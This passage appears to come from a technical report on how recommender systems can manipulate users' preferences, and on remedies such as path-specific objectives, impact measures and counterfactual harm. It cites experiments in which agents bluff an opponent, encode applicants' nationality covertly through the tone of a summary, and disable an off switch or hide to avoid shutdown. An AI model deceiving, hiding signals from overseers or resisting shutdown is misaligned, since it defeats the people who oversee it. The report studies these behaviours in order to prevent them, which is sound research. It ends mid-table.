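$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$

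(Strictly, the path-specific effect is this total minus the total under the default action. The subtraction is the same for every candidate action, so it makes no difference to which one scores best.)

Suppose that on Monday the recommender can show Mira either a piece of commentary or a local report, which is the default. She is slightly more likely to click on the local report. But the commentary would change her tastes, so that on Tuesday she would be much more likely to click on what the recommender shows her.

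| Monday's story | Chance of a click on Monday | Chance she returns on Tuesday | Chance of a click if she returns | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Local report | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ordinary score for commentary is $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, which is higher than the local report's. The path-specific score replaces the 0.9 with 0.5, the chance that Mira would click if her tastes had developed as they would have after the local report. With that change, the local report scores higher. A story that made Mira more likely to return would still get credit for that, because her return is part of the robust state.

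That 0.5 requires counterfactual preferences, because it describes how Mira would respond on Tuesday if she had seen commentary on Monday but had the tastes that a local report would have left her with. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify such scores for effects that extend beyond a single time step. The obstacle is the recanting witness from the previous section. For instance, the variable for whether Mira returned on Tuesday must take its actual value when it affects her clicks and its default value when it affects her later tastes.

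The score's comparison starts afresh at each decision, from whatever the delicate state is by then. In June, the default covers only what would happen to Mira's tastes from June onwards. A designer who wants to judge the feed by $T_0$, her tastes under the chronological list, has to start the default in January and track it from then on.

### Estimating how tastes would have developed

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the missing tastes. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. The designer picks a trustworthy default policy $\bar\pi$, simulates how the delicate state would develop under it, and draws a value from the result:

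$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$

Here $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the current robust and delicate states, and *n* is the number of steps ahead. For Mira, the company would simulate how the tastes of someone like her would develop if she got the chronological list. This requires a simulator that correctly predicts how a feed changes people, which is a large part of what the company didn't know to begin with.

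Even with an excellent simulator, the policy baseline differs from the exact formula. The exact formula uses the same ε for both histories, so the default tastes are Mira's own. The policy baseline draws default tastes from the range that people in her starting position would develop. Drawing them separately from everything else in the calculation assumes cross-world independence among people who start out alike. A programmer could reuse the same random numbers in both simulated histories, but the link between the histories would then depend on how the programmer built the simulator, and no experiment on users could check it.

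A state baseline does not need a default policy. The designer writes a rule for how the delicate state usually changes and applies it to the present state. For example, the rule might be that people come to like their favourite topics a little more each month. This works if the designer knows how tastes tend to develop when nobody is trying to influence them. Few people have read the news under such conditions, so the designer would have to base the rule on people who were using some other feed, and would accidentally be comparing the recommender with that feed.

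The simplest substitute is a fixed state, where the designer measures the person's current tastes and scores everything as if they will stay the same. The frozen preference models discussed later in this report take this approach. It requires no simulator or theory of drift, only a good measurement and some reason to expect little change. Assuming little change is reasonable for Mira's tastes over a weekend, but over several years the system would be scoring recommendations by interests she would have outgrown with any feed.

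In this scheme, ordinary training is the case where the designer fills in the delicate state that the system's own policy produces. The system then has the usual incentive to influence users.

### What a wrong estimate does and does not spoil

All three substitutes remove the instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, even if they are badly wrong. The incentive requires a path from the action through the delicate state to the reward, and the designer removes that path by substituting any value that the action cannot affect. In the example, replacing the 0.5 with 0.1 or 0.7 would change both path-specific scores by the same amount, and the recommender would still gain nothing by changing Mira's tastes.

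The recommender must not be able to influence the value, so Farquhar and colleagues require that it not depend on anything downstream of the action. If the company re-estimated Mira's "default" tastes every evening from that day's clicks, the recommender could influence the estimate through what it showed her, and the incentive would return. They also require that the value not depend on the policy under training, because otherwise the standard proofs that training settles on a best policy would not apply.

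The feed can still be bad for Mira if the company wrongly estimates the tastes she would have had without the recommender. With those tastes, a piece of commentary is worth 0.3 to her and a local report 0.8, so the best feed of ten stories is ten local reports, worth 8.0. If the company's estimate swaps the two values, ten pieces of commentary score 8.0 but are actually worth 3.0. The recommender would then fill her feed with commentary, though it would still have no incentive to make her like it.

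Designers can also make mistakes before they estimate anything. They have to decide which variables to include in the graph, which is difficult when, as Farquhar and colleagues put it, "it is unclear how to carve up reality." They have to measure the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for beliefs and other states of mind. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical choice. If they label Mira's tastes delicate but treat her anxiety about politics as robust, the recommender can still increase its reward by making her anxious.

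### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very small simulated world, where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state.

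They also defined a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, and used it only to judge the results. Neither agent trains on it, because the method is for cases where designers cannot specify such a penalty.

| Agent | Average reward | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The standard agent barges and then takes the short way. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state substitute, so it scores barging as if the person would still be on the path afterwards. The short way would then still be blocked, so the agent takes the long way. Its reward of 1 is low, but a high reward is not a sign of good behaviour here, because the reward function omits something the designers care about.

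The version with random actions tests how the agent responds to a change it did not aim for. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is now in the river. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases. The harm has already happened, and an agent that still took the long way would score lower even on the corrected reward.

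It is less clear that we would want this from a recommender. If Mira's feed had drifted into commentary by accident, a recommender that starts from her current tastes would treat the change as given and serve her more commentary. It would have had no incentive to cause the drift, but it would still exploit it. The ice cream example is also unusually easy for the method, since everybody knows where the person would have stood if the agent had not barged. It therefore tests whether the objective removes the incentive, but not whether we can estimate what would have happened without the agent's influence.

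### A simulated recommender

For a test closer to Mira's case, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and the recommenders are small neural networks that run in 20 parallel environments. At each step, a network receives a sample of users and picks an article type for each. A user clicks with a probability equal to that user type's current interest in the article type, and each click gives the network a reward of 1. Clicking makes a user type more loyal, so it appears more often in later samples. Seeing an article type makes users more interested in it.

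The networks learn to predict clicks from one step to the next. Every 10 steps in a 2,000-step run, the training procedure also replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favours networks whose earlier recommendations made their users easier to please. The researchers applied the path-specific score at this selection step. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty with good service but should not aim to change what people like.

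They tried all three substitutes. The fixed state was the users' starting interests. The policy baseline simulated how interests would have developed if the recommender had picked articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user type's preference for its favourite kind of article grew slightly stronger at every step.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary training. The reductions were similar, though the policy baseline's was slightly larger. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as under ordinary training, as the researchers intended.

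But interests still drifted a good deal. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because people in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommenders caused more because they kept showing each user the same topics. The researchers also tried an earlier remedy, which moves the networks between environments so that they can't benefit from their own changes. At first it reduced drift by slowing learning, but later it improved accuracy, and drift ended up higher than with ordinary training.

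Three quite different estimates gave similar results, which is encouraging and fits the argument that removing the incentive does not depend on a good estimate. We learn much less from the experiment about whether the recommendations suited people's counterfactual interests. The researchers measured how far interests moved and how well the networks predicted clicks, and those clicks came from the interests users actually had. They could not calculate a corrected reward, as they had for the ice cream, because they did not know which interests users ought to have. They could calculate a policy baseline only because the simulation used a known equation for how tastes change, and no real platform has one.

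### Steering people without an incentive to steer them

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, by which Farquhar and colleagues mean that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. They also give the example of a program that makes users type a full confirmation before it deletes their files, which protects them from accidents but not from an attacker.

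Tastes in the simulated recommender were unstable by design, but whether real tastes are stable is an empirical question. No number of good outcomes can prove that a state is stable, though a single bad one can prove that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. The shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X gives some reason to doubt this. Their experiment could not show whether the algorithm had any incentive to cause the shift, but stable opinions would hold up either way.

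Armstrong and Gorman raised the most serious objection to methods of this kind in 2021. A system with no incentive to influence a delicate state can still influence it systematically if the state has mutual information with the reward, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. Suppose the local reports that best suit Mira's default tastes are about crime, and reading them every day makes her fearful. A path-specific recommender shows her these reports because they score highest by those tastes. She becomes as fearful as she would if the recommender had aimed to frighten her. This is not manipulation as Ward and colleagues define it, because their definition requires influence to be both intentional and covert.

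Correlated variables can also distort the score itself. Reading commentary makes Mira like it, but also teaches her who the commentators are and what they are arguing about. Suppose the designers treat her liking as delicate and her knowledge as robust. To score a piece of commentary, their model must predict the clicks of a reader who has gained the knowledge but not the liking. If the two always grow together, the data contain no such reader, and a model that attributes the extra clicks to liking fits the data as well as one that attributes them to knowledge.

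With the model based on liking, Monday's commentary gets its proper score of 0.80, and the local report scores higher. With the model based on knowledge, the chance of a click on Tuesday stays at 0.9 and commentary gets 1.12, as it would under ordinary training, because the designers have cut the path through liking but the same gains reach the score through knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that such effects occur and propose treating them as "incentivized side-effects". They leave these to future research, in which path-specific agents might help. They also point out that several earlier methods depend on an unacknowledged assumption of stability. This is a fair defence against the charge that their method is worse than its rivals, but in making it they concede the objection's main point. A designer who cannot show that a delicate state is stable cannot be sure that removing the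 incentive will protect it.

### What a system loses when it may not influence anyone

The designers could also declare Mira's knowledge delicate, then her mood, and so on through everything that commentary affects. Each addition removes one way for the recommender to steer her, but also one way for it to earn reward by being useful. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method in two small games where this drawback is visible.

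In one game, a player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak player but cannot tell which type it faces. The player earns a reward of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for acting according to its type, by defending if strong or retreating if weak. Without safeguards, the trained agent always defended, bluffing when weak. The researchers then cut the path from the agent's move to the opponent's decision. This left the agent only the reward for acting according to its type, so it became honest and retreated when weak.

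In the other game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a partner, who guesses the number. The signal affects the agent's reward only through the partner's guess. A correct guess usually earns the agent the most, but one time in ten a particular wrong guess would earn it more. When the path to the partner's decision is cut, nothing the agent does affects its reward, so it learns nothing, not even how to report the number truthfully.

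Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the new one fails. Shielding produced the best honest behaviour in both games. However, it needs a safe policy to start from, and here it checked every possible situation, which is practical only in games this small. The second game also illustrates a problem for recommenders, whose influence is sometimes welcome. A path-specific news app earns no reward for awakening an interest Mira would be glad to have, just as it earns none for making her dependent on commentary.

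Later work has used the graphical analysis of incentives more than the path-specific objective itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses causal influence diagrams, the type of graph behind the incentive test, to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the test to agents built on language models. Its method trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Later rewards don't count, so the agent has no incentive to set up tricks that would increase them.

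One of the MONA experiments is directly relevant to the policy baseline. The task was to summarise loan applications and then decide on them, without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a frozen model, one that no longer learns, finished the task. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. An agent can still influence a frozen model that reads what the agent writes, so a company that simulates Mira's default tastes has to keep the recommender's actual choices out of the simulation.

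### Harm that passes through tastes

A path-specific score ignores both what a system gains by changing people and the damage those changes do. Carroll and colleagues call this and similar methods "natural shifts reward", because the methods judge each action by the preferences a person would naturally have had without the system. In their example, clickbait pleases users at first but destroys their trust in the recommendations.

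Suppose a trusting reader gets 3 points of value from a clickbait article and 2 from a good one, while a reader who has lost trust gets nothing from either. One clickbait article destroys that trust. At one article a day for ten days, clickbait gives the reader 3 points in total and good articles give 20. A system that plans for all ten days under ordinary training would therefore choose good articles. The path-specific score is calculated as if the reader still had the trust they would have had without clickbait, so clickbait scores 30 and good articles score 20. A system trained on this safer objective would therefore choose clickbait, even though the reader gets less value from it.

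Serving counterfactual preferences can lead to a change that the person would come to regret. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate living as a poet. He would keep the ambition if he had no assistant, so an assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it pushes him to become a poet.

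Carroll and colleagues use a broader test for incentives that catches these cases. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence preferences if every optimal policy for it makes preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. The influence can be a means to reward or a by-product. The clickbait system has this kind of incentive, although it has no instrumental control incentive on the reader's trust.

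Ward and colleagues see a similar weakness with echo chambers, where a recommender and a user's tastes reinforce each other until the user sees little else. Path-specific objectives do not prevent this, because it can happen without any attempt to change the user. A designer could add a penalty that grows with the change in preferences, but the reward would then depend on the user's preferences again. The recommender would have an incentive to stop Mira from developing new interests, including ones she would have found herself.

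## Impact measures: counting what a system changed when it also changed what people want

A penalty for changing someone's preferences is a special case of an impact measure, which scores how much a system has changed the world. Designers subtract this score from the system's reward so that it does its task without needless disruption. A path-specific objective only withholds credit for changing people's tastes, whereas an impact measure penalizes such changes even when the system gains nothing from them. Impact measures are appealing largely because designers seem not to need a list of what people value, only a requirement that the world stay roughly as it would have been without the system.

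Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of such a penalty into two choices. The designer picks a baseline state $s'_t$, which is the state to compare the present one with, and a deviation measure *d*, which turns the gap between the two states into a number. At each step the agent then receives

$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$

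where *r* is the reward for the task and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase instead of through it but will still break eggs when someone asks it for an omelette.

The baseline need not be a good state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a value to judge performance against. So an impact measure differs from Mira's table, which compared how good two feeds were.

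### Three baselines beside a conveyor belt

This example combines two of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, both of which have a conveyor belt. A robot stands beside the belt in a restaurant. The belt is carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. A vase behind the sushi will fall off the end of the belt and break. The robot's task is to take the vase off the belt, and it gets its reward as soon as it does. Suppose the penalty is one point per step for every object whose condition differs from the baseline.

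The starting-state baseline compares the present with the moment when the robot started. Nobody had eaten the sushi then, so the robot would be penalized once the customer ate it. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, because the agent prevents a change that it would not have caused.

The inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the vase would have broken, so after rescuing it, the robot is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Undoing the benefit of its own task in this way is called offsetting.

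The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state only with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing in the last step. Once the vase is safe, it would have stayed safe during another idle step, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But suppose the robot clears shelf space by placing a bowl on the belt. One step later the bowl is still whole. When it falls, it would have fallen even if the robot had been idle in the step before, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking it.

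Designers can catch such delayed effects with rollouts, which simulate the future with the robot doing nothing more. They compare a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline state. The bowl breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies when the robot puts the bowl on the belt. This method requires a model that predicts the future well, and the rollouts can mislead because the robot does nothing in them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a robot that jumps could not plan its landing in such a simulation.

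Doing nothing can also be a poor default. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Offsetting can also be useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind could blow in and knock over a vase, so we want the agent to close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. With the inaction baseline, it would close the door, but it might also undo its task. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that permits useful offsetting and prevents the harmful kind.

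### Which tastes each baseline needs

When the thing that changes is Mira's taste in news, each baseline calls for a different set of preferences.

| Baseline | Tastes it requires | Can the company observe them? | What the recommender may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Mira's tastes in January | Yes, if it measures them when she joins | Keep her from developing new interests |
| Inaction | Her tastes in June after six months of the list | No, though an experiment gives averages for other users | Steer her back towards those tastes |
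| Stepwise inaction | Her tastes tomorrow if she got the list today | No, though one-day experiments give averages | Change her by steps too small or slow to measure |

Only the starting-state baseline avoids counterfactual preferences, and it does so by attributing every change to the recommender. With the inaction baseline, the missing quantity is $T_0$. Steering Mira back towards $T_0$ might also cause harm. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that reversing an old change can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, by June Mira might have joined a debating society and made friends there.

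The stepwise baseline looks easier to estimate, since the company can randomise a single day's feed among users who have had the same feed until then. But a single day's effect is tiny. In Mira's case, the recommender raised the value of commentary from 0.3 to 0.9 over about 150 days, an average of 0.004 a day. Some of the effect would also arrive late, for instance if one story led her to follow a commentator whose posts changed her tastes over the spring. To include such delayed effects, the company would have to simulate months of her life after each story.

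*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains what a designer assumes by choosing each of these baselines. The starting state is appropriate if the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. Inaction is appropriate if processes already under way would have arranged it well. Stepwise inaction relies on people and other processes to keep rearranging the world in response to the agent. For Mira's tastes, the designer assumes either that her January tastes were fine, that they would have developed well without the app, or that she can be trusted to adjust as she goes along. A company cannot choose between these assumptions by measuring her tastes more precisely.

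### Counting options instead of wants

Designers also need a deviation measure. An obvious candidate is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but the penalty is then at its maximum after any irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count all the states that the agent could have reached. They first define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

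$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor no greater than 1, which lowers the score of states that take longer to reach. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is just the highest possible probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

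$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \displaystyle\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$

Suppose a room has three vases that can be broken but not mended. The room has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 after it breaks two and 0.875 after it breaks all three, even though nobody has told the agent that vases are worth keeping.

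Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward of that kind the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

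$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$

The agent then maximises

$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \dfrac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$

where Scale(*s*) can be the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

The idea is that an act with large side effects makes many goals easier or harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues tested this with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and five were enough in one of their small grid worlds.

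The penalty uses absolute differences because an agent can also gain too much ability. Suppose someone will switch the agent off if it does nothing. By hiding, it could pursue every auxiliary goal better than it could after shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a test with an off switch, where, under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled the switch and agents penalised for any change left it alone.

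Turner and colleagues' off-switch example also illustrates the problem of delayed effects numerically. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch now, it can stay on forever, which is worth 250. If it waits one step before disabling it, it can still collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, even though the agent will be shut down if it never disables it. A version of their agent that made only this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

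The choice of baseline was just as important in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding a penalty based on either relative reachability or attainable utility, with the starting-state baseline, lowered the score to 0, so the penalty caused the harm. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline lowered the score to 0. Both deviation measures did well with the stepwise baseline. They calculated what would have happened without the agent from a perfect model of each world, which Mira's company lacks.

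Neither formula includes anyone's preferences, which is appealing when preferences are hard to specify or liable to change, but leaving them out does not protect them. Suppose a recommender is persuasive enough to move Mira's tastes in any direction and back again. Every state of her tastes then remains reachable, so undiscounted relative reachability gives the change a score of zero. The more easily the recommender can manipulate her, the smaller its measured impact on her. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they concern what the agent itself can bring about. If Mira lost the patience for long articles but the recommender could still do everything it could do before, the penalty would be zero even though she would have fewer options.

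### Which changes matter

Every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, so a useful impact measure has to ignore nearly all of the changes. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against using physical size to decide which changes count. In the argument, an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that within a billion years the planets will be noticeably out of place. Killing every human would be trivial next to this if impact were measured by displaced mass. That ranking is absurd only because people care about human lives and hardly at all about the exact positions of planets in the distant future.

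One response is to list the features that should stay the same. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a list of billions, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. People can write such a list without deciding which way each feature should go, but they still have to decide what belongs on it. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the choice of variables as value-laden. Krakovna and colleagues accept much the same point. They suggest giving each state a weight, because we value some states much more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback.

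To show what happens without weights, Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, most of it toxic. Another produces more waste, but all of it is harmless, such as oxygen. The system chooses the toxic reaction because its waste has less mass. Raising the penalty does not help, because the system keeps choosing the toxic reaction until the penalty is high enough that it shuts the plant down. If the system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage that too.

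In recent work on language-model agents, researchers make such judgements openly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes when evaluating these agents and have done less about them in training. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will spend extra fuel to avoid killing animals when its task objectives do not mention the harm. The test works because its designers had already decided that animals matter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any collection of overseers, such as smaller models or checks for particular dangers.

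When human feedback supplies the weights, the timing of the feedback matters. If Mira's company asks its users in June how much they would mind losing local news, the recommender will already have been changing their tastes for six months. The company's measure of the recommender's impact would then depend partly on that impact.

### The same change as a harm and a benefit

Suppose the editors of Mira's local paper notice that readers now prefer commentary. They stop covering the council and replace two local reports a day with two commentary columns. Nobody asked the recommender to cause this, so it is a side effect. We can judge how bad it is for Mira using the values from the first section. By her June tastes, commentary is worth 0.9 and a local report 0.2, while by her counterfactual tastes, commentary is worth 0.3 and a local report 0.8.

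| | Calculation | Effect on Mira |
|---|---|---|
| By her actual tastes | 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) | +1.4 |
| By her counterfactual tastes | 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) | −1.0 |
| By a count of changed articles | 2 | 2 changes |

A neutral count is the same whichever tastes she has, but the company cannot use it to decide whether to prevent the change. To decide that, the company has to choose which set of tastes to judge the change by, and the change counts as good under one set and bad under the other.

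Using actual tastes would also let the recommender escape the penalty. In January, when Mira mostly liked local reporting, she would have counted the loss of the council reports as damage. If the recommender changes her tastes before the editors drop the reports, the same loss raises its score. Such a measure gives the system an incentive to change people's preferences, even if the designers introduced the measure to protect those people from harm.

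Using counterfactual tastes removes that motive, provided the recommender cannot influence the estimate of them. But the company would then be protecting the council reports for a version of Mira who does not exist, while the actual Mira is pleased with the new columns. As the case of Alice and her fast food suggested, knowing both sets of tastes does not settle which set the company should use.

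### Two linked copies of the world

An instrumental control incentive covers only changes that help the agent to earn reward. An impact incentive also covers side effects. Let $T_\pi(\varepsilon)$ be a user's tastes under policy π, and $T_{\bar\pi}(\varepsilon)$ the same user's tastes under a baseline policy $\bar\pi$. There is an impact incentive on tastes, for a chosen distance δ and threshold *c*, if every optimal policy π satisfies

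$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(T_\pi(\varepsilon),\, T_{\bar\pi}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$

In words, the agent cannot do its best at its own objective without changing people's tastes by more than *c*, whether or not the change is useful to the agent. This is close to the broader test that Carroll and colleagues apply to preferences, but it adds a distance and a threshold.

The graphical test is correspondingly easier to meet. A graph allows an impact incentive on a variable whenever the variable and the reward are both downstream of the decision, even on separate branches. The recommender may therefore have an impact incentive on Mira's sleep, even if her sleep doesn't affect her clicks. A path-specific objective would not address this, but an impact measure could include sleep in its penalty.

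We can draw an impact measure on tastes as two copies of the world that share the same person and the same background variables:

```
 recommender's feed ────> tastes with recommender ────> clicks
                             ^             │
                             │             v
 January tastes ─────────────┤       impact penalty
                             │             ^
                             v             │
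 chronological list ────> tastes with the list
```

The upper copy shows what happens, and the lower copy shows what would have happened under the default policy. The drawing leaves out the feed's direct effect on clicks. The penalty depends on both copies, so its designers, like those of a path-specific objective, need to know what Mira's preferences would have been in a counterfactual world.

The drawing also shows why a penalty for changing Mira's tastes gives the recommender an incentive to control them. An arrow runs from her actual tastes into the penalty, so the recommender gets a higher reward by keeping them close to the baseline.

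Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designers are worried about. If they fear that the recommender will deliberately manipulate people, a path-specific objective removes its incentive to do so while leaving people free to drift or discover new interests. If they have a clear idea of where opinions should stay and fear that extremist content creators will shift them, they may want a recommender that resists the shift. An impact measure can provide that, but the company is then using the recommender to keep people's opinions from changing.

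### Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

Armstrong and Levinstein thought impact measures should compare probabilities, for a reason unrelated to preferences. Small causes can have large and unpredictable effects. If Mira reads one different story in January, she may leave the house a minute later, meet somebody else and take up a new interest. The particular history she would have had without the recommender could therefore differ greatly from her actual one, even if the recommender had no consistent influence on her. An agent penalized for all such differences would incur a large penalty for almost every action and might do nothing at all.

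Lindner and colleagues describe an alternative in which the designer compares two probability distributions, $p(s_t \mid A)$ and $p(s_t \mid B)$, instead of one actual and one counterfactual state. Here *A* is the actions the agent took and *B* is those of the baseline. Both distributions average over every outside disturbance, so accidents that are equally likely either way cancel. In 2021 they considered this promising but knew of no concrete method that used it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, has since used a version of it. In that proposal, an action has side effects if it changes the probabilities for the next state of some designated part of the world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once. The examples of designated parts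 include financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, but not what people come to want.

For preferences, the greater advantage is that an experiment can supply both probabilities. The expected distance in the definition of an impact incentive generally depends on the joint distribution of one person's tastes in two worlds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, does not:

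$D = \displaystyle\sum_{t} P_\pi(t)\, \log \frac{P_\pi(t)}{P_{\bar\pi}(t)}$

Each term uses only the share of users who have taste *t* under each policy. In the company's experiment, 60% of users preferred politics with the recommender and 50% with the list, which gives a divergence of 0.020. The company can calculate the divergence without knowing anyone's counterfactual preferences. Path-specific objectives generally can't be calculated this way, because they depend on a particular person's default tastes together with what happened to that same person under the new policy.

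The drawback is that opposite changes cancel out. Suppose half of all users would prefer politics with the list, and the recommender reverses everybody's preference. Half would still prefer politics, so the divergence would be zero.

Good records reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the earlier example, where half the users read politics before they installed the app, the company could calculate the divergence within each half and average the two. It would get 0.055 instead of 0.020 because it would no longer be mixing two groups that respond differently. The company would still miss changes that cancel out within a group.

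Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures, in Naiff and Goel's restatement, uses many utility functions at once. The designer takes a set of utility functions *u* and background facts *f*, and finds the largest difference that action *a* makes to any expected value:

$\max_{u,\,f}\, \big|\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid f, a] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid f, \varnothing]\,\big|$

Suppose the collection includes both of Mira's sets of tastes as fixed ways of valuing a feed. The recommender's feed is 3.5 better than the list by her actual tastes and 2.5 worse by her counterfactual tastes. The measure takes the larger difference, ignoring its sign, and gives 3.5. It registers a big effect without anyone having to decide which set of tastes is right, and each expected value is calculated within a single world. But because the measure ignores the sign, it would penalize a recommender that served both sets of tastes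 well just as much as one that served them equally badly.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, want a measure that does keep the sign. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Let *a* be the action taken, $\bar a$ the default action, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* the person's utility function. The harm is

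$h(a,x,y) = \displaystyle\int P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}\, dy^*$

To calculate harm, we take what actually happened, work out how likely each outcome $y^*$ would have been under the default, and average the person's losses relative to those outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Cases where the default would have been worse count as zero harm, and a matching formula counts them as benefit. On average, benefit minus harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

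The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Two treatments each raise survival to 80%. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction.

| | Survive | Average benefit | Average harm |
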